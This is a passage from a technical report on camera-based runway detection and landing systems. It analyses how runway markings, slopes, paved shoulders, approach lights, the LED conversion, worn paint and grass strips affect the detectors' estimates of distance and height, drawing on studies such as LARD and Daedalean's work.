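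A pilot briefing from Norway's state airport operator, Avinor (2024), describes the runway edge lines as white, although Norway has a reputation for yellow runway markings, which stand out better against snow. Double yellow lines mark the end of the paved surface and the edges of turn pads, the wider areas where aircraft turn around. At Florø, Brønnøysund and Sandnessjøen, they also mark the edges of the pavement before the start of the usable runway. The briefing's text does not give the color of the numbers, centerline or threshold stripes, so it does not rule out yellow for those. A network that had learned to rely on white paint would need testing on any runway with yellow markings. Such a runway would fall within Daedalean's stated limits, which require only that the markings contrast with the surface.

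Cold climates can affect American markings too. Where freezing ground lifts the pavement, the FAA lets airports paint a marking as a series of lines 10 to 20 centimeters wide, with unpainted gaps no wider than the lines. From a distance, a camera blends paint and pavement, so a marking with equal lines and gaps has about half the contrast of solid paint, even when new. The FAA warns that these markings are harder to see and bans them on Category II and III runways.

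Airports under the same rules can also differ for years while they make changes. Norway is altering its threshold lights and turn-pad markings one airport at a time to meet European rules. Avinor's *Changed Design to Threshold and Runway Lighting* (2018) gives a deadline of 2035/36. A developer who photographed one Norwegian airport could not assume that the next had made the same changes.

### How the pavement changes the calculated position

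A landing system can handle a wide range of runway shapes if it has data on the shape of the runway ahead. ICAO recommends minimum widths from 18 to 45 meters, depending on the aircraft the runway serves, but no maximum.

Paved shoulders can cause the same kind of error as a wrong runway width in the database, even when the database is right. These strips beside the runway protect the ground from jet blast and support an aircraft that runs off the edge. For aircraft with wingspans of 65 to 80 meters, ICAO recommends paving the runway and shoulders to a total width of at least 60 meters. A runway 45 meters wide would then have at least 7.5 meters of extra pavement on each side.

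Suppose an aircraft is one nautical mile (1,852 meters) from the threshold of such a runway. It is on the centerline, descending at three degrees toward an aiming point 300 meters past the threshold, and it is 113 meters above that point. The network takes the outer edges of the shoulders for the runway's edges, but the database gives the correct width of 45 meters. The calculated distance is then

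1,852 × 45/60 = 1,389 meters

The height shrinks by the same factor, to 85 meters, and the descent angle hardly changes:

arctan(85 / (1,389 + 300)) ≈ 2.9°

The system would place the aircraft 463 meters too close and 28 meters too low, but its estimate of the approach angle would be almost correct. By 0.3 nautical miles, the estimated angle would be 0.3 degrees too small. A system that used this height estimate to start the flare at 15 meters would actually start it at 20 meters, and the aircraft might float down the runway before touching down.

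A runway's slope has the opposite effect, since it leaves the distance almost unchanged but distorts the angle. The system measures the aircraft's position relative to the runway's surface. If the runway rises away from the aircraft with slope *s* and the system assumes that it is level, then

apparent descent angle = true descent angle + arctan *s*

For a downhill runway, *s* is negative. ICAO recommends that the overall slope should not exceed 1% on longer runways and 2% on shorter ones, which correspond to angles of 0.57 and 1.15 degrees. The table applies several mistakes to the same aircraft, one nautical mile out:

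| Mistake | Calculated distance to threshold | Calculated height above aiming point | Calculated descent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,852 m | 113 m | 3.0° |
| Includes both shoulders | 1,389 m | 85 m | 2.9° |
| Includes one shoulder | 1,587 m | 97 m | 2.9° |
| Ignores a 1% uphill slope | About 1,852 m | 134 m | 3.6° |
| Ignores a 1% downhill slope | About 1,852 m | 91 m | 2.4° |

An uphill runway is the most dangerous case because it makes the aircraft seem too high. An autopilot that corrected the apparent angle to three degrees would actually descend at 2.4 degrees, or at less than two degrees if the slope were 2%. This would bring the aircraft closer to the ground and any obstacles before the runway. Pilots are prone to the same illusion.

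Including only one shoulder also shifts the apparent centerline. The aircraft in the example would seem to be about 3 meters to one side, and an autopilot correcting for this would settle 3.75 meters from the true centerline. This could happen if snow covered one shoulder but not the other.

A map check may not catch either mistake. At one nautical mile, the limit in the earlier example would be 42 meters. The shoulder edges are only 7.5 meters from the runway's edges, so the detection would pass. Comparing the calculated distance with the satellite distance would reveal the shoulder error, but only a comparison of heights would reveal the slope error.

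Daedalean's system avoids the basic slope error by storing the slope of each runway. One slope value per runway is not always enough, though, because ICAO allows the slope to change by up to 1.5% between neighboring sections of longer runways and 2% on shorter ones. Where the slope changes, the runway's edges bend in the image and do not meet at a single vanishing point. Software could try to measure the slope in flight by comparing the vanishing point with the horizon from the inertial sensors, but a one-degree error in those sensors would be larger than the effect of a 1% slope.

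Runways also slope sideways to drain water. Most are highest along the centerline, but some tilt to one side, typically by 1.5%. If the system treated such a runway as level, it would misestimate the aircraft's bank angle by 0.9 degrees and, at a height of 113 meters, its sideways position by 1.7 meters.

Runway length matters less to the calculation, because perspective compresses the far end in the picture. For the same aircraft and a 2,400-meter runway, adding 60 meters of pavement at the far end would move that end by only a third of a pixel in a LARD 2.0 picture. Length affects the camera's view mainly by determining where the aiming point is painted and how many touchdown-zone bars follow.

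Where runways cross, airports continue the markings of the more important runway and interrupt the other's, including its centerline. A precision runway takes priority over a non-precision one, and both take priority over a visual one. The FAA lets airports move the less important runway's aiming point by up to 61 meters to avoid the crossing. If the marking is moved the full 61 meters, an aircraft descending toward it at three degrees would cross the threshold about 3 meters higher or lower. The crossing pavement also interrupts the edges that a network such as Daedalean's has to follow. LARD can include such views, because Ducoffe and colleagues allow a second runway in the picture as long as the aircraft is outside that runway's approach cone.

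### Which markings a network needs

The most direct way to measure the effect of runway markings would be to erase or repaint one marking at a time in the same pictures and record how the errors change. A simulator could also show one runway with ICAO markings and then with FAA markings. Balduzzi and colleagues' blurring tests were less specific, because a blurred area can contain pavement, edges and several markings.

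A detector that finds a runway from 3,000 meters in the LARD 2.0 pictures must rely mostly on the runway's outline and surroundings, because the threshold stripes are less than one pixel tall at that range. Removing the stripes should have little effect on detection there, but it could matter much more close in, where they are prominent.

Daedalean's extractor measures the two long edges and the near end of the runway, so side stripes probably matter more to it than the number or the touchdown-zone bars. ICAO requires side stripes where the runway does not contrast with its shoulders, which is where a network would need them most. But in the LARD 2.0 pictures, a 0.9-meter-wide stripe is less than one pixel wide beyond about 800 meters. A network might therefore count the shoulders as runway at long range and exclude them closer in, which would make the calculated distance jump during the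 approach.

A network that finds a runway's corners could mistake the outermost threshold stripes for them. On an American runway 150 feet wide, the stripes span only 138 feet, so the network would overestimate distance and height by about 9%, and a flare based on that height would start late. Developers who use the stripes to label corners need to allow for the gap between the stripes and the runway's edges, which varies with runway width and between countries.

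An approval can state limits for runway width, length, slope and type of approach, because ICAO requires airports to measure or describe them. The approval can also name the marking schemes on which developers tested the network. ICAO's list of required runway data does not include paved shoulders, so someone would have to check pictures of each runway for these and for local variations in the paint.

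## Approach and runway lights, and the change to LEDs

At night or in fog, a camera can detect a runway's lights well before its painted markings. The operating limits for Daedalean's system and for LARD cover only daylight, so most tests so far have used images in which the lights hardly matter. A system meant to do the work of Category III equipment would depend on the lights.

### Approach-light layouts

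Approach lights stand before the threshold and extend the runway's centerline toward the aircraft. Most layouts also have crossbars, rows of lights at right angles to the centerline that help pilots judge distance and keep the wings level. The table's 2019 US counts come from Fercho (2021), *Approach Lighting Systems in the U.S. National Airspace System and Flight Performance*, a review for the FAA.

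| Layout | Where | What the camera sees | Length before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALSF-2 | About 153 US runways, for Category II and III | White bars every 30 m, red bars on both sides near the runway, two crossbars, 15 flashing lights | At least 730 m |
| MALSR | About 900 US runways, for Category I | White bars every 61 m, one crossbar, five flashing lights in the outer part | At least 730 m |
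| MALS, MALSF | US runways with less space | The inner part of a MALSR, with no flashing lights or three | About 430 m |
| Calvert | The UK and some other countries | A white centerline with several crossbars, wider the farther they are from the runway | Usually about 900 m |

An ALSF-2 has about 260 lamps and a MALSR about 70, including the green threshold lamps. The simplest American system is little more than a row of strobe lights, and many small runways have no approach lights. Some ALSF-2 systems can switch to a sparser layout like the MALSR's in better weather, so a camera can record two different patterns at the same runway.

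A few places have lead-in lights with no standard layout. At New York's Kennedy airport they guide pilots around the final turn to runway 13L, and at Missoula, Montana, they mark a path between mountains. A network could not learn either pattern from other airports.

From 3,000 meters away, the LARD 2.0 camera in the earlier examples records a 3,000-meter runway about 26 pixels tall, and 730 meters of approach lights add another 16. If a detector drew its box around both the runway and the approach lights, the overlap with the true box would be just over 60%, so the detection would count as correct under the 50% standard but not the 75% one.

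In pose estimation, the same confusion could be dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is one nautical mile from the threshold on a three-degree descent, and the system estimates the aircraft's height correctly but mistakes the outermost approach light for the near end of the runway. It would calculate a distance of 1,122 meters instead of 1,852 and a descent angle of 4.5 degrees instead of three. An autopilot that corrected the angle would steer for a point about 430 meters short of the runway. A network trained only on runways without approach lights could not have learned to distinguish the lights from the runway's near end.

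Crossbars could help a system judge distance in fog, when one may be the only object of known width in view. But their widths vary between layouts, and from bar to bar within the Calvert layout. A system that mistook a 30-meter bar for a 20-meter one would underestimate the aircraft's distance from it by a third.

### Edge lights and glide-path lights

Edge lights can make a runway look wider than it is. ICAO lets airports put them up to 3 meters outside the runway's edges, so the two rows beside a 45-meter runway may be 51 meters apart. If a network measured the gap between the rows and the software calculated distance using the runway width in its database, every distance would come out 12% too short. On a 23-meter runway the error could reach 21%. In daylight the same network might measure to the edge of the pavement and avoid this error.

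Many runways also have lights that show pilots whether they are on the right descent path. A precision approach path indicator (PAPI) is a row of four lights beside the runway, each of which looks white from above a certain angle and red from below it. For a three-degree approach, the four angles are usually about 2.5, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.5 degrees, so a pilot on the path sees two white lights and two red. The older visual approach slope indicator (VASI) typically has two sets of lights, one farther along the runway, and a pilot on the path sees white in the near set and red in the far one.

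A camera system that could read these lights could independently check its descent angle. In the earlier example, a system that ignored a 1% uphill slope led the autopilot to descend at 2.4 degrees, where all four PAPI lights would be red. The network would have to learn both patterns, though, and some runways have neither.

### One airport, several pictures

The lights at an airport can change within minutes. *Airspace Nightlights* (2015) describes how a pilot can turn on a runway's lights by clicking the microphone. At US airports with this equipment, three, five or seven clicks usually select low, medium or high brightness, and the lights go out after 15 minutes. A pilot who clicks again during the approach can change the lighting between one image and the next. At airports with a control tower, controllers adjust the lights to suit the weather and pilots' requests.

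One night of test flights may therefore cover only one light setting. An unlit runway may be closed, since airports turn off the lights on closed runways, or it may be open but dark because no pilot has turned the lights on by clicking the microphone.

### Why infrared cameras lose LEDs

An incandescent lamp shines because its filament is hot. A hot object radiates most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometers, of about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins. For a filament at 2,900 kelvins, this is 1.0 micrometer, in the near infrared. Human vision ends at about 0.7 micrometers, so most of the lamp's output is invisible.

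A light-emitting diode (LED) produces light from electrons that release a fixed amount of energy, not from heat. In a typical white LED, a coating converts some of a blue chip's light to longer wavelengths, and the output fades out near the end of the visible range. This makes LEDs efficient. *LED Airport Lighting Behavior in Real-World Conditions* (Snyder, Scarpone and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 to 150 lumens per watt for LEDs, compared with 15 to 20 for incandescent lamps.

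Enhanced flight vision systems (EFVS) came to rely on the infrared that incandescent lights give off as waste. According to Aerospace America, one maker's first-generation systems used cameras sensitive from 1 to 5 micrometers, a range in which a white LED emits almost nothing. The change to LEDs therefore puts a large benefit at risk. In 108 low-visibility approaches reported by Kramer, Harrison and colleagues in *Visual advantage of enhanced flight vision system during NextGen flight test evaluation*, infrared EFVS gave pilots two to three times the visual range they had through the window.

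The FAA says it tested different LEDs with EFVS in the field, but the account from the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2025) includes no measurements. The FAA went ahead with LEDs. It advises pilots to break off the landing if the LEDs make their sensor perform worse, unless they can still see enough to continue.

Some airlines and charter companies are allowed to set off for an airport, or begin an approach, in lower visibility than usual because their EFVS has a proven advantage. That advantage was proven with incandescent lights, and FAA's *Vision* (2025), a newsletter for EFVS users, warns that the FAA may reduce or refuse this permission where the lights are LEDs.

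### Where the replacement stands

Airports began installing LEDs in 2007, mostly in taxiway lights and other airfield fixtures. The FAA started converting its medium-intensity approach lights to LEDs in early 2024 and expected the work to take six to eight years. By March 2025 it had converted 28 of 1,032 systems. RTCA's *59th Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that installation would resume in March 2026 at 12 to 15 systems a month, all of them medium-intensity systems with runway alignment indicator lights (MALSRs). At that rate, the FAA would finish the remaining thousand or so between late 2031 and early 2033.

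Until then, lamps may differ between neighboring airports with the same layout, and between two runways at one airport. The FAA notes each conversion in its airport directory, but this can take up to two months, according to RTCA's minutes.

Adding infrared emitters to the lamps would solve the problem on the ground. NBAA reports that Savannah and Las Vegas have them on certain runways, and the FAA is researching them. But the FAA's *Vision* (2026) says that the agency has no plans to include them in its own lamps, and that the heaters some LEDs have for melting snow may not be warm enough to help. The hardware is also bulky. One doctoral project developed an LED that emits at 2 micrometers, but replacing one approach lamp would take 20 to 40 of them, according to *Light-Emitting Diodes in Airfield Lighting Applications* (Hu, Mofle and colleagues, 2022).

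The alternative is to change the camera. Rockwell Collins announced a sensor covering several wavelength bands that could detect LEDs (AIN, *Rockwell Collins Unveils Enhanced Vision System That Can Detect LED Runway Lighting*, 2013), and other makers have followed. Aircraft with older sensors still face the problem.

### What an ordinary camera records

A visible-light camera like Daedalean's can see LEDs, often more clearly than the incandescent lamps they replace. Snyder and colleagues pointed a camera at 12 lamps, 1,800 and 2,400 feet away, for nine months on Cape Cod. They measured how strongly each lamp stood out from the pixels around it, on a scale where 0.02 was barely visible. In one low-visibility picture, two LED edge lights scored 0.08 and 0.18, while two incandescent ones scored 0.03 and 0.05. LEDs were generally brighter over the whole test, but one LED edge light scored either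 well above both incandescent ones or about the same as the stronger one, depending on which visibility sensor they used for the comparison. All the lamps were at full power, so the test does not cover the lower settings that airports use on clear nights.

Brighter lamps do not always help. In better visibility, the measured contrast of the brightest lamps stopped rising, and Snyder and colleagues suspect that the lamps had saturated the camera. Mixing LEDs with older lamps can also cause problems. Hu and colleagues quote a pilot who landed at Reno in 2016, when the runway had new LEDs on the centerline and old lamps on the edges. The pilot wrote that the centerline "nearly blinds you" while the edge lights were barely visible. In such lighting, a network that measures a runway by its edges would miss the edge lights.

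Colors vary too. LED colors are more saturated than incandescent ones, and the rules are loose enough that the same color can differ between manufacturers. In one endurance test that Hu and colleagues describe, every white LED drifted toward yellow.

LEDs can also flicker. Some dim by switching on and off faster than the eye can follow, staying on for a smaller part of each cycle. If a lamp is on for *a* milliseconds in every *T* and the camera's exposure lasts *b*, the chance that a picture taken at a random moment catches any light is

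(*a* + *b*) / *T*

as long as this is less than one. Assume a lamp that pulses 120 times a second, so that *T* is 8.3 milliseconds, and is on for 2 of them. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the chance is 36%.

The misses might not be random, either. Daedalean's camera takes six pictures a second, so a lamp that pulses 120 times a second completes exactly 20 pulses between pictures. Every picture is therefore taken at the same point in the lamp's cycle, and the light would appear in all of them or in none. If the lamp pulsed 120.1 times a second, the light would be visible for 3.6 seconds, disappear for 6.4 and then return, and the tracking software might lose the runway while the light was missing.

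An exposure of at least 8.3 milliseconds would always catch some light. Cameras generally use longer exposures in the dark, so the risk is probably greatest around dusk. The risk also depends on the lamp's electronics, so the fault could appear at one airport but not at another with the same layout.

Controlled flicker could help a camera detect the lights. Kerr (2008), in *Enhanced detection of LED runway/approach lights for EVS*, proposed using satellite time signals to pulse the lights at half the camera's frame rate. The lights would then appear in every other picture, so subtracting one picture from the next would remove the background. The pulses could also carry a code identifying the runway, which would help a system choose between parallel runways.

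### Detectors trained on other lights

The best evidence on how well detectors work at night comes from Airbus and its academic partners. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime real photographs of eight US airports that were absent from training. Scores are average precision from 0 to 100, averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

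| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day, from 19 airports | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half of them at night, from 199 airports | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, simply mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Because both tests use the same eight airports, the detector's unfamiliarity with them cannot by itself explain why the first detector did so much worse at night. Two more complex ways of combining the real and simulated images gave similar night scores, 42.0 and 43.8.

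The simulated night scenes probably account for much of the improvement, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the simulated set also added 180 airports and Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained only on simulated daytime images. Even the best detector scored more than 20 points lower at night. Boxes that included the approach lights could be part of the reason, since the score is an average over ten overlap thresholds and a box with just over 60% overlap meets only three of them.

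The scores are not broken down by layout or type of lamp, so they do not show whether a network that learned from MALSRs would work with a Calvert system. A developer could test this in a simulator by changing only the lights on one runway. The American conversion program makes a similar test of lamps possible at real airports, because a dozen or more runways get LEDs every month while their layout, pavement and surroundings stay much the same. A developer could record night approaches before and after the change. At runways that can switch between ALSF-2 and the sparser layout, a developer could also compare the two patterns on a single evening.

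Without such results, an approval for night landings could list the light layouts and lamp types on which the developer tested the network. In the United States an operator can look up both, so lights are easier to include in a parameter-based approval than most of what the camera sees. The operator would have to keep checking, because an airport could change its lamps within months of qualifying.

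## Runway surfaces, from worn pavement to unmarked grass

Daedalean's system accepts only runways with a marked, hard surface that is "fairly maintained". Runway surfaces form a range, although that wording suggests two kinds. New concrete with fresh paint is at one end, a mown strip on a farm is at the other, and old asphalt with gray paint and weeds in the cracks is in between. A network trained on well-kept runways may start to fail on worn pavement, well before the grass end of the range.

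### Asphalt, concrete and repairs

New asphalt is almost black and reflects about 5% of sunlight. After some years, as the binder wears away and exposes the stone beneath, it reflects 10% to 15%. Concrete darkens as dirt builds up, from 35% or 40% when new to between 20% and 30%. New concrete is therefore at least seven times as bright as new asphalt, while old concrete is only about twice as bright as old asphalt. A dataset that records only "asphalt" or "concrete" misses much of this variation.

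How well a runway stands out also depends on the ground beside it. *The Visibility of Airport Runways* (1956) reports brightness measurements at 30 airfields, where the contrast between runway and terrain varied widely. It recommends building runways from materials that contrast with the ground, so that pilots can see them from farther away in bad weather.

Repairs can mislead a network more than age does. Airports sometimes resurface only the middle of a runway, where most of the wheels run. If the central 30 meters of a 45-meter runway were new black asphalt and the outer strips were old and pale, a network that mistook the black part for the whole runway would calculate every distance and height as 50% too large. A system that started the flare at a calculated 15 meters would actually start it at 10. Paved shoulders cause the opposite error, an early flare, which is usually less dangerous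 than a late one.

Crews also fill cracks with black sealant. Many cracks follow the joints between paving lanes, so the sealant leaves long dark lines parallel to the runway's edges, the kind of line Daedalean's extractor measures. But a line 10 centimeters wide is much narrower than a pixel in the extractor's 128-pixel crop, so whole patches and resurfaced lanes probably matter more.

### Rubber and rain

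*How frequently should runway rubber removal be performed?*, an article by the rubber removal company Hog Technologies, says each landing leaves at least a pound (454 grams) of rubber on the runway. Airports remove the rubber because it makes the surface slippery. The FAA's *AC 150/5320-12C* (1997) suggests removing it every two years where fewer than 15 jets a day land on the same end of a runway, and every two months where more than 210 do. At 210 landings a day, nearly 6 metric tons of rubber would build up between cleanings.

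Tire rubber covers the white paint of the aiming point and touchdown-zone bars. On concrete it also leaves a dark band down the middle of the runway. A cleaning crew can remove most of the rubber overnight, along with some of the paint, so a network that relies on tire marks could perform differently from one week to the next. A developer who visits once sees only one stage of this cycle, and it may be hard to predict when the next cleaning will happen. At US military airfields, managers have judged by eye whether a runway needs cleaning, and the pavement group TSPWG warns in its guidance that this can lead them to clean too often or at the wrong time.

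Rain changes a runway's appearance more quickly. Smooth water reflects about 2% of the light when seen from directly above. From an aircraft on a three-degree approach, the line of sight is almost parallel to the surface, and the reflected share is about 72%. A flooded runway therefore reflects the sky beyond it much like a mirror. Less than 30% of the light from the paint and pavement passes through the water's surface toward the aircraft, so the contrast between them falls by more than 70%.

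Real runways are rarely that smooth. The texture of the pavement breaks up a thin film of water, and many runways have grooves cut across them to drain it. The US military criteria in *UFC 3-260-02* require grooves on new and resurfaced runways unless the surface is porous. The standard American groove is only about 6 millimeters wide, far too narrow for a landing camera to resolve. A grooved runway and an ungrooved one could therefore look identical in dry weather and very different after rain, so a parameter-based approval that allowed wet runways would need to list grooving.

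### When paint falls below a contrast limit

Balduzzi and colleagues require Daedalean's extractor to work on images with a contrast between 25 and 95. Assume that contrast means the standard deviation of pixel brightness, a common definition, on a scale from 0 to 255. Across the threshold stripes, paint and gaps cover about equal areas, so the standard deviation there is half the difference between their brightnesses. If the camera records a surface of reflectance *r* as a brightness of 250*r*, the contrast is

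125 × *c* × (*p* − *s*)

where *p* is the reflectance of the paint, *s* is that of the pavement and *c* is the share of the paint still in place. The table assumes that fresh white paint reflects 80% of the light and dirty paint 50%.

| Pavement | Paint | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| New asphalt (5%) | Fresh, complete | 94 |
| Old asphalt (12%) | Dirty, complete | 48 |
| Old asphalt (12%) | Dirty, half gone | 24 |
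| New concrete (35%) | Fresh, complete | 56 |
| Old concrete (25%) | Dirty, complete | 31 |
| Old concrete (25%) | Dirty, half gone | 16 |

Paint that is half worn away falls below the limit of 25 on either old surface. On old concrete, paint falls below the limit when only a fifth of it has worn away.

An airport might see no reason to repaint markings that have become too faint for the camera. *Development of Methods for Determining Airport Pavement Marking Effectiveness*, a study for the FAA, proposes three checks: a transparent grid to measure how much paint remains, an instrument to measure fading, and another to test the glass beads that reflect light at night. A marking must pass all three, but the limit for coverage is only 50%. On old concrete, a marking with 60% coverage could pass the grid check and still be too faint for the camera.

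Fading light can reduce these contrasts further. Daedalean's test camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds. Once the exposure reaches that maximum, halving the daylight halves every contrast in the table. The contrast of dirty but complete paint on old asphalt would then drop from 48 to 24.

Daedalean's limit would not catch any of this because it applies to the whole crop, not to the paint. Suppose paint covers 1% of the crop with a brightness of 200, and the rest has an average brightness of 80 and a contrast of 40. Removing all the paint lowers the overall contrast from about 42 to 40, so the picture still passes easily. An approval that depended on visible markings would need a separate limit for them. The grid check could supply that limit and define "fairly maintained" numerically, but the limit would have to be stricter for concrete than for asphalt.

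Some designs depend on paint much more than Daedalean's does. The software of Paul and colleagues shrinks each picture to 128 by 256 gray pixels, divides it into 16-by-16 squares, and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each square. On dark pavement, the brightest pixels are mostly paint. On pale concrete with worn paint, many would be bare concrete, and the centerline would fade from the 8-by-16 grid that the network receives. The software also shifts the grid's brightness to a fixed average, which corrects for a darker day but cannot restore lost contrast. The published scores all come from one simulated runway, so they don't measure how much worn paint would hurt performance.

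White runway paint can also turn yellowish-brown. New Hampshire's transportation department found that iron in the stone of some asphalt causes this stain (NHDOT, 2020). The department tested different paints at Laconia, one of the affected airports. Because the stain comes from the local stone, markings can differ in color between airports that follow the same marking standard.

Airports have no universal schedule for repainting runway markings. A busy runway may need new paint in the touchdown zone more than once a year, while a quiet one can go several years. Minnesota tests the paint at its airports to help decide when to repaint, according to Midwest Flyer's *All About Airport Pavement Markings*, but elsewhere the decision is often a matter of opinion. An operator will usually need a recent photograph to know the condition of the paint at an unfamiliar airport.

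### Airfields without pavement

The United States has nearly 20,000 landing facilities, about 5,000 of them open to the public. According to federal statistics, roughly three quarters of the public ones have paved runways, but only about a third of the private ones do. A "hard surface" limit therefore excludes around 11,000 facilities, more than half, though some of these are heliports and seaplane bases, where a runway detector isn't needed. The limit excludes a much smaller share of flights, because most traffic goes to paved airports. A "marked" limit also excludes the many private paved strips that have no markings.

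Unpaved runways also have uses beyond recreational flying. Scheduled flights use gravel runways in Alaska and northern Canada, and aircraft in Antarctica land on ice. Dirt and grass strips serve farms, ranches and remote villages, and may be the only landing sites within reach of a pilot whose engine has failed.

ICAO recommends edge markers on an unpaved runway when its surface does not stand out from the surrounding ground. If there are no runway lights to hold them, the markers should be flat boards at least 1 by 3 meters, or cones up to 50 centimeters tall. The FAA suggests in its design guidance that markers be lightweight cones or reflectors no more than 400 feet (122 meters) apart. It advises against tires and barrels, which could damage an aircraft that hit them, but owners of private strips use whatever materials they have.

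These markers help a pilot more than they would help a system like Daedalean's. In the extractor's crop, the runway fills about a third of the width, or 43 pixels. On a 30-meter-wide strip, each pixel covers at least 0.7 meters, so a cone takes up less than one pixel and mostly disappears. A network would have to detect the cones in the full-resolution image and then fit a line through them. On a 600-meter strip with cones at the maximum spacing, it would have about six on each side to fit.

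### What goes wrong on a grass strip

People mark the runway's edges in each training picture, and on grass they may have to choose between the mown edge, the worn wheel tracks and the line between the cones. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a network can learn its annotators' systematic errors, and that test scores will not reveal them because the test labels contain the same errors. If everyone who labels a set of grass strips includes the mown margin, the network will include it too and still score well.

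The database width may be no more reliable. Owners of private strips often supply the figures, and mowing can change the real width from month to month. If the database lists 30 meters and the owner mows only 24, every distance and height comes out 25% too large.

A strip whose width varies along its length causes a less obvious error. Daedalean's formula assumes that the two edges are parallel, so that they meet in the picture at a point infinitely far away. If the strip narrows, the extended edges meet on the ground at a distance *D* beyond the near end. For an aircraft at height *h* and distance *Z* from the near end, the calculated height is then

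*h*′ = *h* × *D* / (*Z* + *D*)

If a 600-meter strip narrows steadily from 30 meters wide at the near end to 25 at the far end, its extended edges would meet 3,600 meters beyond the near end. An aircraft 1,000 meters short of the near end and 60 meters up would seem to be only 47 meters up.

Landing from the other end is more dangerous. The strip then widens from 25 to 30 meters, so the extended edges meet behind the aircraft and *D* is −3,000 meters. The calculated height is 90 meters instead of 60. The distance is correct in both cases if the system uses the width at the near end, but the calculated angle from the near end up to the aircraft is 5.1 degrees instead of 3.4. An autopilot using this angle would descend too steeply and could reach the ground before the strip. A 5-meter taper is hard to see, and a strip between trees or fences can easily have one.

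Comparing the horizon calculated from the strip's edges with the one from inertial sensors would help detect these errors. In this example, the edges appear to meet 1.7 degrees above the true horizon when the strip widens and 0.7 degrees below it when the strip narrows. Sensors with an error of one degree could reveal the 1.7-degree mistake, which is more dangerous, but might miss the smaller one.

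### Methods that do not need paint

The most common alternative to measuring a runway's corners and lines is segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as runway or background. Software can then find the centerline from the middle of the labeled area. *Methods and Results*, a 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method on two public datasets of airport runways and had a median sideways error of 2.04 pixels. Most of the large errors came from images where the labeled and true runway areas overlapped by less than 70%.

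Vague edges would make such pictures more common. On a 30-meter strip, a 70% overlap corresponds to placing each edge about 6 meters too far out, an easy mistake where mown grass meets slightly longer grass. But if both edges are too far out by the same amount, the middle is still right. Segmentation could therefore be good enough to line an aircraft up with a grass strip even when the measured width is useless for calculating distance. Height would then have to come from another source, such as satellite navigation or a radio altimeter.

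Methods developed for paved runways can also rely on assumptions that fail on grass strips. *BARS* (2022), the runway dataset drawn mostly from the X-Plane simulator, introduced two additions to existing segmentation methods, both of which exploit the regular shape of runways. Assuming a regular outline is reasonable for pavement, but where a grass strip bends or narrows, that assumption could put the predicted edges in the wrong place.

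*Visual Segmentation for Autonomous Aircraft Landing on Austere Runways* (Owens, 2025), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, addresses runways that lack markings. A network segments the camera image to find the runway, and software estimates the aircraft's pose by comparing the camera's view with satellite images. Owens tested the method on simulated data and real drone data. Because the satellite image has a known scale, the method could work without a reliable published runway width, but the image must be recent enough to match the strip.

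Other researchers do without a designated strip. *Free LSD* (2018) describes a small fixed-wing drone that looks for its own landing site as it flies over:

1. Software divides each picture into uniform regions, and a classifier labels each one as grass or not grass.
2. It follows the regions from picture to picture and uses the drone's movement to build a three-dimensional model of the ground.
3. It marks the hazards and selects the touchdown point farthest from any of them.
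4. It chooses an approach direction using its estimate of the wind, and stores the best sites in case of an emergency.

Dhami and Ignatyev, in *Semantic segmentation based mapping systems for the safe and precise landing*, likewise use segmentation to help drones land in unknown areas. Mapping the ground on a first pass would suit strips that change with every mowing, because the aircraft would use measurements made minutes earlier instead of a surveyed database. However, this requires an extra pass at low altitude, which an aircraft without engine power cannot make. A light airplane also needs several hundred meters of firm ground, while a drone can land in a small clearing. In addition, a classifier might label a field of young wheat as grass.

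A pilot could also point out a strip that the detector missed. Daedalean's system already has the pilot select one of the runways that the detector finds, and on a similar display the pilot could touch both ends of the missed strip. The touches would show which strip to use, but not exactly where it is. From 3,000 meters away, a 30-meter-wide strip is only 9 pixels wide in a LARD 2.0 picture, so a touch that missed by 5 pixels would be 17 meters off.

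There seems to be no public test of these methods on nearly as many unfamiliar airports as the 130 in LARD 2.0. Such a test would need as many randomly chosen sites as one on paved runways. It would also need several visits to each site, because a grass strip's appearance depends so much on mowing and rain.

### One model or two

One argument for using a single model is that runway surfaces don't divide cleanly into types. A cracked asphalt runway with almost no paint left may look more like a dirt strip than like new concrete, so any dividing line would separate similar runways. A system with two models would also need a way to choose between them, and errors in that choice would be most likely on those similar runways. Training on more varied images may help with paved runways too, as mixing image sources seemed to do in LARD 2.0.

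A detector that accepts mown strips as runways has to accept shapes that also occur on farms, such as tracks, hay fields and firebreaks. It might then report more false runways near paved airports. The LARD 2.0 detector trained to detect more runways scored lower on the narrower task, though mostly because of how the test counted the extra detections.

Pilots also find the two kinds of runway differently. Stephens, in *How do you spot and land on an unpaved runway?*, advises identifying a strip by its charted position, heading, dimensions and nearby landmarks, not by color alone. Cappi and colleagues, however, want a runway detector not to depend on the surroundings, which is reasonable where the runway has paint and sharp edges. At a grass strip, the landmarks may be the most reliable evidence available, though checking them against a map is safer than letting a network memorize them.

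Developers could test whether paved and unpaved runways need separate detectors. They could train one detector on paved runways alone and another on both kinds, then compare them at the same held-out paved airports. If the combined detector did as well, separate detectors would be unnecessary.

The case for treating grass strips separately is clearer for pose estimation, because the formula requires parallel edges and a known width, which more training images would not supply. Separate approval is also easier to justify than a separate detector. Soft ground can stop a landing aircraft abruptly, and wet grass can lengthen its landing run by a third or more, but a camera may not show either condition. Stephens tells pilots to inspect the surface when necessary and to break off the landing if its condition remains in doubt. An approval for grass strips would have to specify who judges the surface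 when the pilot cannot.

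## Surrounding landscape, terrain and season

A runway detector should ideally ignore the landscape, as Cappi and colleagues recommend, but the surroundings contain useful information. For example, a long gap in a forest suggests a runway, and the horizon shows how the camera is tilted.

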